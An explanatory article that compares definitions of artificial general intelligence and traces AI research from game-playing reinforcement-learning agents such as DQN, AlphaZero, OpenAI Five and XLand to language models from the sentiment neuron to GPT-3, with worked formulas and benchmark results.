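# From game-playing agents to large language models: the scaling route to AGI and the evidence for it

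## Background: two ways of training, and what general intelligence is taken to mean

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is the usual name for a machine that can do most of the mental work people do, unlike a machine built for one job such as chess. Mark Gubrud coined the phrase in a 1997 article on military technology, and Shane Legg and Ben Goertzel popularised it among computer scientists in 2001, according to the Google DeepMind paper *Position* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023).

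Around 2016, the leading AI laboratories, including DeepMind in London and OpenAI in San Francisco, expected general intelligence to come from agents that learn by trial and error, and they trained those agents mainly in games. A new neural network design, the transformer, appeared in 2017. Over the following years, the laboratories moved at different speeds to large language models (LLMs), such as the one behind ChatGPT. These are large neural networks that first learn to predict text. Some researchers now claim that LLMs already contain the essential mechanism of general intelligence, even if they still lack other things. Others dispute this, partly because the two sides often mean different things by general intelligence.

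### Learning by trial and error

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains an agent, by trial and error, to choose actions that earn more reward. At each step, the agent observes the state of its surroundings and picks an action. It then receives a number, the reward, and enters a new state, but it is not told which action would have been right. The agent's policy is the rule that maps its observations to an action, or to probabilities over actions.

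Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, illustrate the difficulty with a playground slide. With rounder numbers than theirs, the game has two states, the bottom and the top. At the bottom the agent can rest, which pays 1 point, or climb, which pays nothing. At the top it always slides back down, which pays 16. An agent that looks only at the next reward will rest for ever. To reward foresight, RL usually maximises the discounted return, the sum of all future rewards with later ones shrunk:

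$$G = r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \dots$$

Here $r_1$ is the next reward, $r_2$ the one after it, and $\gamma$ (gamma) is a discount factor between 0 and 1. With $\gamma = 0.95$, resting forever is worth 20 points and alternating between climbing and sliding is worth about 156. Resting is better only if $\gamma$ is below 1/15. The discount factor also limits the agent's planning to roughly $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps ahead, or 20 in this case. A reward a hundred steps away keeps less than 1% of its value.

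A simple way to learn the game is to keep a table with an estimated return for each action in each state, all zero at the start. After every step, the agent updates the entry for the action it took to the reward it received plus $\gamma$ times the best entry in the state it reached. Resting soon looks better than climbing, whose entry is still zero, so the agent must sometimes act at random, say one time in ten, to try climbing. The first climb doesn't change the entry for climbing, but the slide that follows raises the entry for sliding from the top above 16. The second climb adds some of that value to the entry for climbing, which then exceeds the entry for resting, and the policy changes.

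Chess, Go and video games have far too many states to list in a table, so a neural network estimates the values or chooses the actions directly. In a two-player game, the agent can practise against copies or earlier versions of itself, which researchers call self-play. With or without self-play, training takes a great many attempts and requires a clear score, both of which games easily provide.

### Learning by predicting text

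An LLM reads text as a series of tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each position it gives a probability to every token that might come next. Training compares those probabilities with the token that in fact came next, and the measure of error is the loss, the average negative log-probability of the true next token:

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} \ln p(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

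$N$ is the number of predictions, $x_t$ is the true token at position $t$, and $p$ is the probability the model gave it after reading the tokens before it. Take the sentence "The ferry leaves at noon", count each word as one token, and suppose a model gives these (invented) probabilities:

| Text so far | True next token | Probability | Negative log |
|---|---|---|---|
| The | ferry | 0.01 | 4.61 |
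| The ferry | leaves | 0.20 | 1.61 |
| The ferry leaves | at | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| The ferry leaves at | noon | 0.05 | 3.00 |

The loss is the average of the last column, 2.48, which is what a model would score by guessing among about twelve equally likely tokens each time. Training then adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to make the true tokens slightly more probable. If the probability of "noon" rises to 0.10, the loss falls to 2.30. The loss can never reach zero, because the words before "noon" would fit equally well if the ferry had left at nine.

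The slide-climbing agent learned from a delayed score, without being told what it should have done. Text contains the right answer at every position, so nobody has to label it, and there is an enormous amount of text.

The transformer made it practical to use that much text. Its central operation, attention, lets the network use information from other positions in a text when processing each one. For every token the network computes a query (roughly, what information is relevant to this position), a key (what information this position contains) and a value (the information it passes on). It compares the query at one position with the keys at earlier ones, turns the matches into weights, and takes the weighted sum of the values. After "at" in the example, the network might put heavy weight on "ferry" and "leaves" and so favour times over places. Recurrent networks, the older design, read a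 text one token after another, and each step depended on the result of the last. During training, a transformer computes all positions at once, with later tokens hidden from earlier positions so that the model cannot copy the answer. Graphics processors are very good at this kind of parallel arithmetic. The trained model still generates text one token at a time.

The first and broadest stage of training an LLM is pre-training, in which it learns to predict the next token across a very large body of text. Everything afterwards is called post-training, which includes imitation of good answers and RL. In RL from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, a separate network learns to predict which one they prefer, and its prediction becomes the reward. The state is the text so far, the action is the next token, and the policy is the LLM itself. LLMs are now trained in both ways, so "LLM"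 in current debates rarely means a pure text predictor.

A trained model can also learn a task from its prompt, which is called in-context learning. If three examples show a made-up rule, such as adding "zu" to the names of animals, the model can apply it to a fourth animal. The model's weights do not change, so it does not keep the rule once the prompt is gone.

### Definitions of general intelligence

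Legg and Hutter surveyed definitions by psychologists and condensed them into one sentence: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." They then wrote it as a formula:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V^{\pi}_{\mu}$$

The agent's policy is $\pi$, and $\Upsilon(\pi)$ is its "universal intelligence". Each environment $\mu$ is a rule that gives the probability of the next observation and reward after any history of play. $E$ is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1, a cap that removes the need for discounting. $V^{\pi}_{\mu}$ is the total reward the agent can expect in $\mu$. $K(\mu)$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes $\mu$. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight, so one that needs 20 bits counts about a thousandth as much as one that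 needs 10.

This extends the RL set-up to every possible game. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, scores badly because chess is one environment with a small weight, and the machine gets almost no reward in the others. Legg and Hutter rank it below a crude learner that only keeps a table of which actions have been rewarded. But nobody can compute $K$ exactly, and they admit that they do not know how well a human would score. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the emphasis on many environments but rejects the appeal to simplicity. The problems people care about do not necessarily have short descriptions.

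François Chollet objects to the absolute scale itself. Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, argues that human intelligence is itself specialised, fit for a broad range of human tasks and poor at most conceivable ones, and that a useful measure has to take that range as its scope. He also separates intelligence from skill. A developer can buy skill at any known task, either by building the solution in or by supplying unlimited practice. What he measures is the efficiency with which a system acquires skill. Schematically, each task contributes

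$$\frac{\text{skill} \times \text{generalisation difficulty}}{\text{priors} + \text{experience}}$$

and the measure averages this over the tasks in scope, weighted by how much each one matters. Priors are the share of a solution already present in the system before it starts on the task. Experience is the relevant new information it receives while learning. Generalisation difficulty is the extent to which success in the test requires something other than the simplest rule that fitted the training examples. Chollet gives a small case: a learner sees that the point −0.75 on a line is "false" and 0.15 is "true". The shortest rule is that positive numbers are true, and it fails when the test presents −0.1 as another "true".

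Chollet's measure barely penalizes an LLM for the vast amount of irrelevant text it was trained on, because only information relevant to the task goes into the denominator. An LLM would rate highly if it learned a truly new task from three examples, but not if its training text had included thousands of similar tasks, even if it got a perfect score. For a model trained on much of the internet, it is often hard to tell which of these happened. Chollet's ARC puzzles are meant to exclude such prior exposure, and the latest edition, ARC-AGI-3, consists of unfamiliar games. He does not present his definition as the only valid one. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a commentary written as a dialogue, accepts that efficient learning is one manifestation of intelligence but questions whether the whole everyday notion reduces to it.

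Morris and colleagues grade AI systems by what they can do, regardless of how they learn or think. A system has to demonstrate its abilities but does not have to be deployed. The framework has two axes, performance and generality, and generality covers a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. An "Emerging" AGI is equal to an unskilled human or somewhat better. "Competent" requires at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults on most tasks, and "Expert" requires the 90th. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) report in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* that the upper levels are "Virtuoso", at the 99th percentile, and "Superhuman", above all humans. In September 2023 Morris and colleagues placed ChatGPT and its rivals at Emerging, with Competent performance on some tasks, such as writing short essays.

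The scheme is easy to understand but hard to apply. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Kasirzadeh and Gabriel criticise it for treating generality as a choice between "narrow" and "general", and propose five levels of breadth instead. Morris and colleagues themselves wrote that unambiguous grading would need a standard set of tasks. Three years later, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), which builds on their levels, still found no adequate set, arguing that existing tests neither cover human cognition nor compare systems robustly with people.

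In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) define an AGI as an AI system that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They measure ten abilities, based on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory of human abilities, which psychologists derived from a century of test results: general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, on-the-spot reasoning, working memory, long-term memory storage, memory retrieval, visual processing, auditory processing and speed. Each counts for 10%, and AGI requires 100%; GPT-5 scored 57%. They concede that the equal weights are a choice, and a system can have a high total despite a fatal weakness in one ability. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that the definition also does not say whether performance under careful prompting is enough.

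### One imagined system

Suppose a laboratory builds a model and then freezes its weights. The model outperforms nine in ten skilled practitioners at most written tasks and passes the human tests for nine of the ten abilities, but it retains nothing from one conversation to the next. Its training text contained worked examples of nearly everything it does well. To learn one of the few kinds of puzzle the text did not cover, it needs a hundred examples, while a person needs three.

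Hendrycks and colleagues would give the model 90% and not call it AGI. They discuss almost exactly this case and compare the missing memory to amnesia. On the levels of Morris and colleagues, it is probably an Expert AGI. However, they require the ability to learn new skills without saying how long a new skill must last, so a strict reader could deny that the model is general at any level. It scores low on Chollet's measure because most of its skill came from exposure, and it learns slowly where it lacks that exposure. Legg and Hutter's formula gives a score but sets no threshold for general intelligence. That score would depend heavily on how the model handles simple interactive problems, where the frozen weights might hurt little as long as the whole history of play fitted into the prompt.

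All four could agree on every fact about the machine and still disagree about whether it is AGI. Readers therefore learn little from a headline that a model is or is not AGI unless they know which definition it uses.

### Three versions of the claim about LLMs

The boldest version is that LLMs are already generally intelligent. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig of Stanford argued this in a 2023 essay, because the models of the day could do an open-ended range of things nobody had directly trained them to do. Agüera y Arcas still holds this view in Musser's September 2026 *Scientific American* article, *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*: "We got AGI when we started to have language." He treats generality and level of ability as separate dimensions, so that a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first LLMs were general but barely articulate. Morris and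 colleagues agree that generality is crucial but reply that it has to come with reliable performance; a system that can attempt mathematics but often gets it wrong is not yet general enough in their sense. Broad tests and records of real work would be direct evidence for or against this version once the two sides agree on what level of performance is enough.

The core claim is more modest about present systems. It holds that LLMs have the essential mechanism of general intelligence, though they may fall short of it today, and need only more scale or additions around them. According to the scaling hypothesis, enlarging known methods will provide most of what is missing. Others expect to add new components. Hendrycks and colleagues, for example, suggest that a module that continually adjusts a model's weights might supply the missing long-term memory. A gap in today's models refutes the claim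 that they are already general, but it does not refute the core claim if the gap closes with scale or with an addition that leaves the LLM at the centre. The relevant evidence is therefore about trends and mechanisms. Scaling measurements show whether the gaps shrink, experiments inside networks show what they learn from prediction, and tests on unfamiliar games show whether their abilities extend to situations the training text did not cover.

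In *On the Measure of a Model*, Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025) distinguish generality, which is breadth of performance, from what they call realism, the belief that an inner property named intelligence explains the performance. They argue that only generality belongs in evaluation, and so would question whether the core claim is about anything real. Part of their evidence is that models which score higher on Chollet's ARC puzzles do not reliably win in LMArena, where users vote for the answers they prefer. This is a good reason not to treat one test as a measure of intelligence. It weakens the core claim less, because that claim needs only a shared learning mechanism that produces many abilities, and such a mechanism could exist even if no single score captured it.

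According to the third version, LLMs are useful components that lack the core, and general intelligence will need a different central mechanism. Not all critics of present systems go this far. Joscha Bach, an early AGI researcher, told Musser that a truly intelligent system would not need to take in the whole internet. His complaint is about efficiency, like Chollet's, and a believer in the core claim could treat it as a fault to repair. Bakshi (2026), in *What General Intelligence Requires*, a preprint by a lawyer, goes further and argues that general intelligence faces separate kinds of constraints, from the grounding of symbols to the demands of institutions, and that neither continued scaling nor any single design change can meet them all. Theoretical arguments like this one can show where to look. A failure that persisted through larger models, more RL and added memory would be much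 stronger evidence, as would a rival design that succeeded where LLMs had stalled.

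## What game-playing agents achieved, and how little of it transferred

Besides providing a clear score, games let RL researchers run thousands of matches at once without wearing out a robot. Games also come in a rough order of difficulty, so researchers who had solved one could move on to a harder one. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes games as stepping stones towards real-world problems, from backgammon in 1992 through chess in 1997 to Atari in 2013.

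RL agents went on to beat some of the world's best human players. But most could play only the game they had been trained on, and their scores often fell sharply on new levels of that game.

### Atari, Go and chess

Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013), in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the slide-climbing agent's table of values with a neural network, the deep Q-network or DQN. Its input is the last four screens of an Atari 2600 game, shrunk to 84 by 84 grey pixels. Its output is one number $Q(s,a)$ for each joystick action $a$ in the situation $s$, an estimate of the discounted return that will follow. After each action, the estimate gets a new target by the same rule as the table's entries:

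$$y = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$$

Here $r$ is the reward just received and $s'$ is the new situation. Suppose the network's estimate for "left" is 2.0, the move earns 1 point, and the best action on the next screen has a value of 1.5. With $\gamma = 0.99$ the target is 2.485, so training raises the estimate for "left" slightly.

Consecutive screens are nearly identical, and a network that learns from them in order can adjust too much to whatever is happening at the moment. DQN therefore stores its last million experiences and learns from random samples of them, a technique called experience replay. Google Research's *From Pixels to Actions* reports that DQN's performance collapsed without it.

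Mnih and colleagues trained DQN on seven games with the same network design and settings, using ten million frames of training. It beat all earlier methods on six games and a human expert on three. According to Papernotes' *Nature DQN*, a set of reading notes on the 2015 paper, a larger version that year beat earlier RL methods on 43 of 49 games. It also scored at least 75% on 29 games, on a scale where random play is 0% and a professional tester is 100%.

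DQN worked across Atari games, but it had to be trained separately on each one. Part of its success came from assumptions in the network's design that suit Atari screens. In *State of the Art Control of Atari Games Using Shallow Reinforcement Learning*, Liang, Machado and colleagues (2015) built similar assumptions into simple linear features and got results competitive with DQN's.

Go rewards looking ahead, so DeepMind combined neural networks with search. AlphaGo, which beat the champion Lee Sedol in March 2016, first learned to imitate human games and then improved through self-play. Its successor AlphaGo Zero dropped the human games. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, then extended the method to chess and shogi (Japanese chess) under the name AlphaZero. It starts with random weights and repeats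 the following steps:

1. For the current position, the network outputs a probability for each move, $\mathbf{p}$, and an estimate of the final result, $v$.
2. A tree search runs 800 simulated continuations. Each one follows moves that have a high probability, lead to good estimates, or have had few visits so far.
3. The share of visits each move received gives a new set of probabilities, $\boldsymbol{\pi}$, and the program draws its move from them.
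4. When the game ends, the rules give the result $z$: 1 for a win, 0 for a draw, −1 for a loss.
5. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the error below, and the next games use the improved network.

$$l = (z - v)^2 - \boldsymbol{\pi}^{\top} \log \mathbf{p} + c\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

The first term pulls the estimate towards the actual result, the second pulls the network's move probabilities towards those of the search, and the third keeps the weights $\theta$ small. Suppose the network gives a move a probability of 10%, but 400 of the 800 simulations go through it because the positions it leads to look good. The target for that move is then 50%. The next search starts from a better guess and finds even better moves. An LLM learns from the same kind of loss as the second term, except that its target is the true next token.

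Silver and colleagues tested AlphaZero in 100-game matches against leading programs:

| Game | Self-play games | Training time | Opponent | Won | Drawn | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 44 million | 9 hours | Stockfish | 28 | 72 | 0 |
| Shogi | 24 million | 12 hours | Elmo | 90 | 2 | 8 |
| Go | 21 million | 34 hours | AlphaGo Zero (3 days' training) | 60 | – | 40 |

The training times are short because 5,000 specialised chips generated the games in parallel. Someone who played ten games of chess a day for sixty years would finish about 220,000, or 0.5% of AlphaZero's total. During play, however, AlphaZero examined only 80,000 chess positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million, because its network directed the search to promising moves.

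Silver and colleagues used almost the same settings for all three games but trained a separate network for each, so a network trained on chess could not play Go. They also gave the program the exact rules of each game, which it needed to simulate moves during its search.

### Longer games with hidden information

Both players in Go see the whole board, and a game takes about 150 moves. In Dota 2, two teams of five players, each controlling one "hero", fight over a map that is mostly hidden from each side. In a 45-minute match, OpenAI's agent, OpenAI Five, made about 20,000 decisions, choosing each time among 8,000 to 80,000 possible actions.

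OpenAI Five used no tree search. It learned by proximal policy optimization (PPO), which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*. PPO is a policy-gradient method, meaning that it adjusts the probabilities of actions directly. If an action turned out better than the network expected, training makes it more likely, and otherwise less likely. A large change based on one batch of games can ruin a good policy, so the usual form of PPO limits how much the network can gain from any single change:

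$$L = \mathbb{E}\left[\min\left(\rho A,\ \text{clip}(\rho,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A\right)\right]$$

The advantage $A$ is how much better the action did than expected, and $\rho$ is the action's new probability divided by its old one. With $\epsilon = 0.2$, if a good action had a probability of 10%, raising it past 12% doesn't increase the objective any further. The agent then plays more games and updates again. Schulman and colleagues found that PPO was much simpler to implement than its predecessor, trust region policy optimization, and needed less experience.

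OpenAI Five trained against its latest version in 80% of games and against older versions in the rest. Its reward included gathering resources and killing opponents as well as winning. Training took 180 days, spread over ten months, and used about 770 petaflop/s-days of computation, or roughly $7 \times 10^{22}$ operations. On 13 April 2019, OpenAI Five beat OG, the reigning world champions, by two games to none. OpenAI then let the public play against it for four days. It lost 42 of 7,257 games, a win rate of 99.4%. Berner and colleagues counted as wins the 3,140 games that the human teams abandoned; without those games, the rate is 99.0%.

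OpenAI Five played a reduced version of Dota 2, with 17 of the 117 heroes and without items that let a player control several units at once. Hand-written scripts decided the order in which heroes bought items. The agent received the game state as about 16,000 numbers, not as an image. An earlier version lost a game in August 2018 after the audience deliberately picked bad heroes for it (OpenAI, 2018). A poor line-up would handicap any team, so that defeat alone does not show that the agent was brittle.

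The team unintentionally tested how well an agent's learning carries over when its set-up changes. The game and the network's design changed about every two weeks, and the team transplanted the old weights into the new set-up more than twenty times. Afterwards they trained a new agent from scratch in the final set-up. It needed about a fifth of the computation and won over 98% of its games against the original. Transplanting the weights had saved months of retraining, but the original agent had levelled off below what an agent trained from scratch could reach.

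DeepMind's AlphaStar played StarCraft II, another real-time strategy game with a hidden map. DeepMind (2019) first trained it to imitate human replays, which was enough to beat the game's built-in "Elite" opponent in 95% of games. It then trained through self-play in a league, where some agents trained specifically to beat others, making it harder for an agent to rely on a single strategy. The final version outranked 99.8% of officially ranked human players, according to *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*.

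### New levels of a familiar game

All these agents played the games they had trained on. Nichol, Pfau and colleagues (2018) complained in *Gotta Learn Fast* that RL researchers tended to "train on the test set". As an alternative, they took 58 levels from three *Sonic the Hedgehog* games and held back 11 for testing, using Gym Retro, OpenAI's software for turning old video games into training environments. An agent could train on the other 47 levels without limit, then had a million timesteps, about 18 hours of play, to learn each test level. Most of the objects and scenery in the test levels also appear in the training levels, but the layouts are new.

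An agent gets 9,000 points for reaching the end of a level, plus up to 1,000 for speed. Its score is the average over the whole test period, so early failures lower it.

| Player | Practice on training levels | Mean test score |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | None | 1,489 |
| JERK, a script that ignores the screen | None | 1,904 |
| Rainbow, an improved DQN | None | 2,749 |
| Rainbow | Yes | 2,969 |
| PPO | Yes | 3,128 |
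| People | Two hours | 7,438 |

Practice doubled PPO's score, so some of what it learned transferred. Rainbow's gain was within the margin of error. After an hour on each test level, people scored more than twice as much as the best agent, although they already knew about gravity, doors and swings. JERK, which tries simple moves and replays the button sequences that scored best, still beat the version of PPO that had no practice. An agent can therefore score respectably on a level without understanding it.

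OpenAI turned the benchmark into a public contest with newly designed levels. According to OpenAI's *Retro Contest* (2018), the best entry scored 4,692 out of a theoretical maximum of 10,000. The leading teams had tuned or extended PPO and Rainbow, and one team found that training on several levels made Rainbow perform worse. Keen Technologies, the company of the game programmer John Carmack, fairly objects in its slides *Research Directions* that the benchmark allows a million timesteps, which is plenty to learn a level without any transfer.

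Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018), in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, removed the extra practice. In their game, CoinRun, a character runs and jumps past obstacles to a coin at the far right. A generator produces as many levels as the experimenter wants. Cobbe and colleagues trained agents with PPO on sets of different sizes, always for 256 million timesteps, and tested them on unseen levels with their weights frozen. They tried DQN's network design and a deeper one called IMPALA. The percentages of levels completed were:

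| Training levels | DQN design: training levels | DQN design: new levels | IMPALA: training levels | IMPALA: new levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.5 | 66.8 | 99.4 | 66.6 |
| 1,000 | 95.7 | 72.5 | 97.7 | 84.8 |
| 4,000 | 90.2 | 78.4 | 97.7 | 95.9 |
| 16,000 | 89.2 | 87.6 | 98.0 | 97.8 |
| Unlimited | 90.9 | 90.0 | 98.1 | 98.3 |

After training on 100 levels, both agents completed almost all of those levels but failed a third of new ones, so they had largely memorised what they were trained on. Training on more levels closed the gap, and the deeper network closed it with far fewer levels. Generalisation therefore improved with both more varied experience and a better network, which is encouraging for anyone who expects scale to produce it. But the agents needed thousands of levels to generalise in a game that consists of running right and jumping. In a harder variant, where the agent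 has to explore platforms to collect several coins, agents trained on 100 levels scored 14.0 on those levels and 2.2 on new ones. The gap nearly disappeared with 25,600 training levels.

Even if an agent does as well on unseen CoinRun levels as on the ones it trained on, this only shows that it has mastered one level generator, because all the levels share the same controls, goal and kinds of obstacles.

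### Universe and the problem of rare rewards

OpenAI had already attempted something much broader with *Universe*, released in December 2016, which let an agent operate a computer through screen pixels, a keyboard and a mouse. In principle, any program a person can use could become a training environment. The first release had about a thousand environments, mostly Flash games, along with 80 small browser tasks that ranged from clicking a particular button to answering an email in a simulated inbox.

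In the announcement, OpenAI wrote that existing agents "twitch randomly through tens of millions of trials" and begin each new task from nothing. It called AlphaGo narrow because nobody could explain the rules of another board game to it and then play that game with it. OpenAI wanted a single agent that would use its experience of many Universe environments to master unfamiliar ones quickly. Ilya Sutskever, one of OpenAI's founders, told MIT Technology Review that the most important product would be general-purpose algorithms that could apply such experience to new problems.

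An agent learned a fast version of Pong in an hour and beat human scores, and RL also worked on several racing games. In some of the browser tasks, however, the agents could not find the reward by exploring.

Suppose booking a flight takes ten correct clicks in a row and the reward arrives only after the last. If every page offers 20 things to click and the agent chooses at random, its chance of success is

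$$\left(\frac{1}{20}\right)^{10} \approx \frac{1}{10{,}000{,}000{,}000{,}000}$$

At one attempt per second, the first success would take about 325,000 years on average. Until then every attempt earns zero reward, so the agent has no evidence that one click is better than another, and a faster learning algorithm doesn't help. Assuming only 20 options also understates the difficulty, because Universe screens had 1,024 by 768 pixels and the agent could click any of them.

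If a reward instead followed each correct click, the agent would need about 20 tries to find each one, or around 200 for the whole booking. Many Atari games work this way. In *Pong*, for example, a player moving at random sometimes hits the ball and scores. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, however, the player must cross a room of ladders and hazards to fetch a key before scoring anything, and the 2015 DQN scored zero.

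Human examples can supply the missing successes. If an agent imitates people well enough to get each click right 80% of the time, it completes all ten clicks in about 11% of attempts, and RL can improve it from there. OpenAI found that imitation solved browser tasks on which RL had run into exploration problems. AlphaStar got a similar head start from human replays. In *Playing Atari Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning and Human Checkpoint Replay*, Hosu and Rebedea (2016) started training on *Montezuma's Revenge* from points that human players had reached. This shortened the chain of actions the agent had to discover, and its scores improved substantially.

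Better exploration can also help agents learn without human examples. A 2020 system succeeded on 57 Atari games with a controller that adjusted how the system learned in each one, according to *Learning to Play* (2026). But exploration methods did not give any agent the general knowledge of buttons, forms and airports that makes booking a flight easy for a person. Andrej Karpathy, who worked on Universe's web agent, later said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that the project had come far too early.

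### Agents that did adapt to new tasks

The best evidence that RL could produce broader ability came from DeepMind's XLand, a 3D world in which software generates both the landscapes and the games. *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (2021) describes agents that trained on a vast number of these tasks without human demonstrations. Each generation began by learning from the best agent of the previous one. The final agents performed respectably on almost all the games kept out of training, and failed completely only on a small percentage that were also impossible for humans.

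A successor, AdA, can also improve within a new task. It gets several trials at the same problem and carries a memory of earlier trials into later ones, while its weights stay fixed. An LLM does something similar when it picks up a rule from examples in its prompt. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023) compares AdA with human players on 30 hand-written tasks that AdA had not trained on. Both improved from trial to trial, and on most tasks AdA's scores rose at least as steeply as the humans', especially over the first few trials.

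This result is evidence against the claim that RL agents can only memorise. AdA made good use of a handful of attempts, where DQN would have needed a great many. The likely reason is the variety of AdA's training, since agents in CoinRun also generalised once their training was varied enough. But AdA's new tasks came from the same world as its old ones, XLand, with the same physics and the same kinds of objects and goals, so Chollet's measure would count much of its earlier training as relevant experience. AdA could not do unrelated tasks, such as booking a flight, that a person who can solve XLand puzzles can do.

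Earlier training, even on a wide range of tasks, could make an agent worse at learning a new game that had little in common with them. Keen Technologies' slides cite Gato, a single network that DeepMind trained on hundreds of tasks, as a case where learning a new game from scratch worked better than adapting the existing network.

### What a win can show

A victory over a world champion shows that trial and error can discover excellent play, and AlphaZero discovered it without human examples. OpenAI Five also showed that RL can handle hidden information and long delays. Its play improved when its designers extended its planning horizon to between six and twelve minutes, or thousands of decisions. These abilities are important parts of intelligence, and in 2016 it was far from obvious that existing methods could achieve them.

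A win is much weaker evidence that the winning agent is general, because a general method can produce a narrow agent. AlphaZero's method worked for three board games, but each trained network could play only one and would score little higher than Deep Blue under Legg and Hutter's formula. To test an agent's generality, researchers have to give it tasks it has not seen and limit its practice on them, as in the Sonic and CoinRun experiments. The results of those experiments were far less impressive than those of the championship matches.

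Berner and colleagues conjectured that their method could solve any continuous, zero-sum game between two teams, provided that hundreds of thousands of copies of the game could run in parallel. An accountant's job doesn't meet these conditions, because it has no opposing team, no running score and no simulator that can run through a year of the work overnight.

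## How the laboratories moved from games to language, 2017 to 2023

By the time OpenAI Five beat the Dota 2 world champions in April 2019, OpenAI had built two of the language models that would displace its game-playing agents. OpenAI pursued both lines of work for about three years, and DeepMind did so for longer. Papers and announcements from those years record the results and how the researchers interpreted them. Later recollections add motives, but they come from people who knew how the work had turned out, some of whom were testifying in a lawsuit.

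### A network that learned sentiment from reviews

For *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment* (2017), Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever trained a network at OpenAI to predict the next character in 82 million Amazon product reviews, totalling 38 billion bytes of text. The recurrent network had 4,096 units, each holding a number that changed as the network read. Training took a month on four graphics processors.

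The researchers then used those 4,096 numbers to classify sentences from film reviews as favourable or unfavourable. They ran each sentence through the network, took the numbers at the end, and fitted a simple linear classifier to them. It got 91.8% right on a standard test, the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, compared with 90.2% for the previous best, a combination of 30 models. According to OpenAI's *Unsupervised sentiment neuron* (2017), the classifier needed only 11 labelled examples to match one earlier system that had trained on 6,920.

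A single unit carried almost all the information about sentiment. Its value rose sharply at words like "best" and fell sharply at words like "horrendous". On film reviews from the website IMDB, a threshold on this one number classified 92.30% correctly, compared with 92.88% using all 4,096 numbers. When Radford and colleagues held the unit at a positive value, the network generated favourable reviews, and at a negative value it generated mostly complaints.

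The network had no labels showing which reviews were complaints. Tracking the reviewer's mood helps with prediction because a happy review and an angry one are likely to continue differently after "I gave this to my son and he".

The network did much worse outside product and film reviews. It judged Yelp reviews of businesses slightly less well than a simple classifier based on short word sequences, and it did poorly at comparing the meanings of picture captions. A later analysis found that a classifier lost little accuracy without the sentiment unit, so the network must have stored sentiment elsewhere too. OpenAI described the underlying phenomena as "more mysterious than clear", and suggested training on broader text and trying the same approach on video. The April 2017 result was promising, but OpenAI did not present it as a route to AGI.

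### From GPT-1 to GPT-3

Google researchers published the transformer two months later, and OpenAI used it for three language models in the next three years.

| Model | Published | Parameters (weights) | Training text | How it learns what task to do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1 | June 2018 | 117 million | 7,000 books | Further training on labelled examples |
| GPT-2 | February 2019 | 1.5 billion | 8 million web pages (40 GB) | A suitable prompt |
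| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 175 billion | Mostly web text (570 GB) | A prompt, usually with a few examples |

Radford, Narasimhan and colleagues, in *Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training*, trained GPT-1 on unpublished books, including adventure, fantasy and romance novels. Books contain long stretches of continuous text, so the model could learn how a passage depends on something many sentences earlier. The team then trained it briefly on labelled examples of each task, a step called fine-tuning. They added only one new output layer and a few marker tokens. For a multiple-choice question, the model processed the passage, the question and one of the answers as a single text and scored the combination. It did this for every answer and selected the one with the highest score.

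GPT-1 set records on 9 of 12 datasets, often beating systems designed for a single task. For instance, it chose the right ending for a short story 86.5% of the time, up from a previous best of 77.6%. On a small dataset of 2,490 examples, where it had to judge whether one sentence implies another, it scored 56.0%, below an older system's 61.7%.

To find out where the gains came from, Radford and colleagues removed or replaced parts of the method one at a time. The full system averaged 74.7 across eight tests. Replacing the transformer with a one-layer recurrent network lowered the average to 69.1. Without pre-training, the full system's average fell to 59.9, so training on books contributed far more than the transformer. The books were largely fiction, but they helped the model judge grammar and recognise when two sentences meant the same thing.

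The team also tested the model without fine-tuning. To classify the sentiment of a film review, they added the word "very" to the end and checked whether "positive" or "negative" was the more probable next word. Methods like this worked better as pre-training went on, which suggested that the model was learning tasks because they helped it predict text.

OpenAI built GPT-2 around the possibility that a language model could learn tasks from ordinary text. *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (2019) explains that machine learning systems needed hundreds to thousands of examples to generalise well. To learn how to do new tasks, a system might therefore need that many tasks, each with its own dataset and measure of success, and researchers would struggle to build them all by hand. *Universe* had a similar problem, since each environment needed its own program and reward. But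 the web already contains examples of tasks, such as questions followed by answers and French sentences followed by English translations, which people wrote for other purposes.

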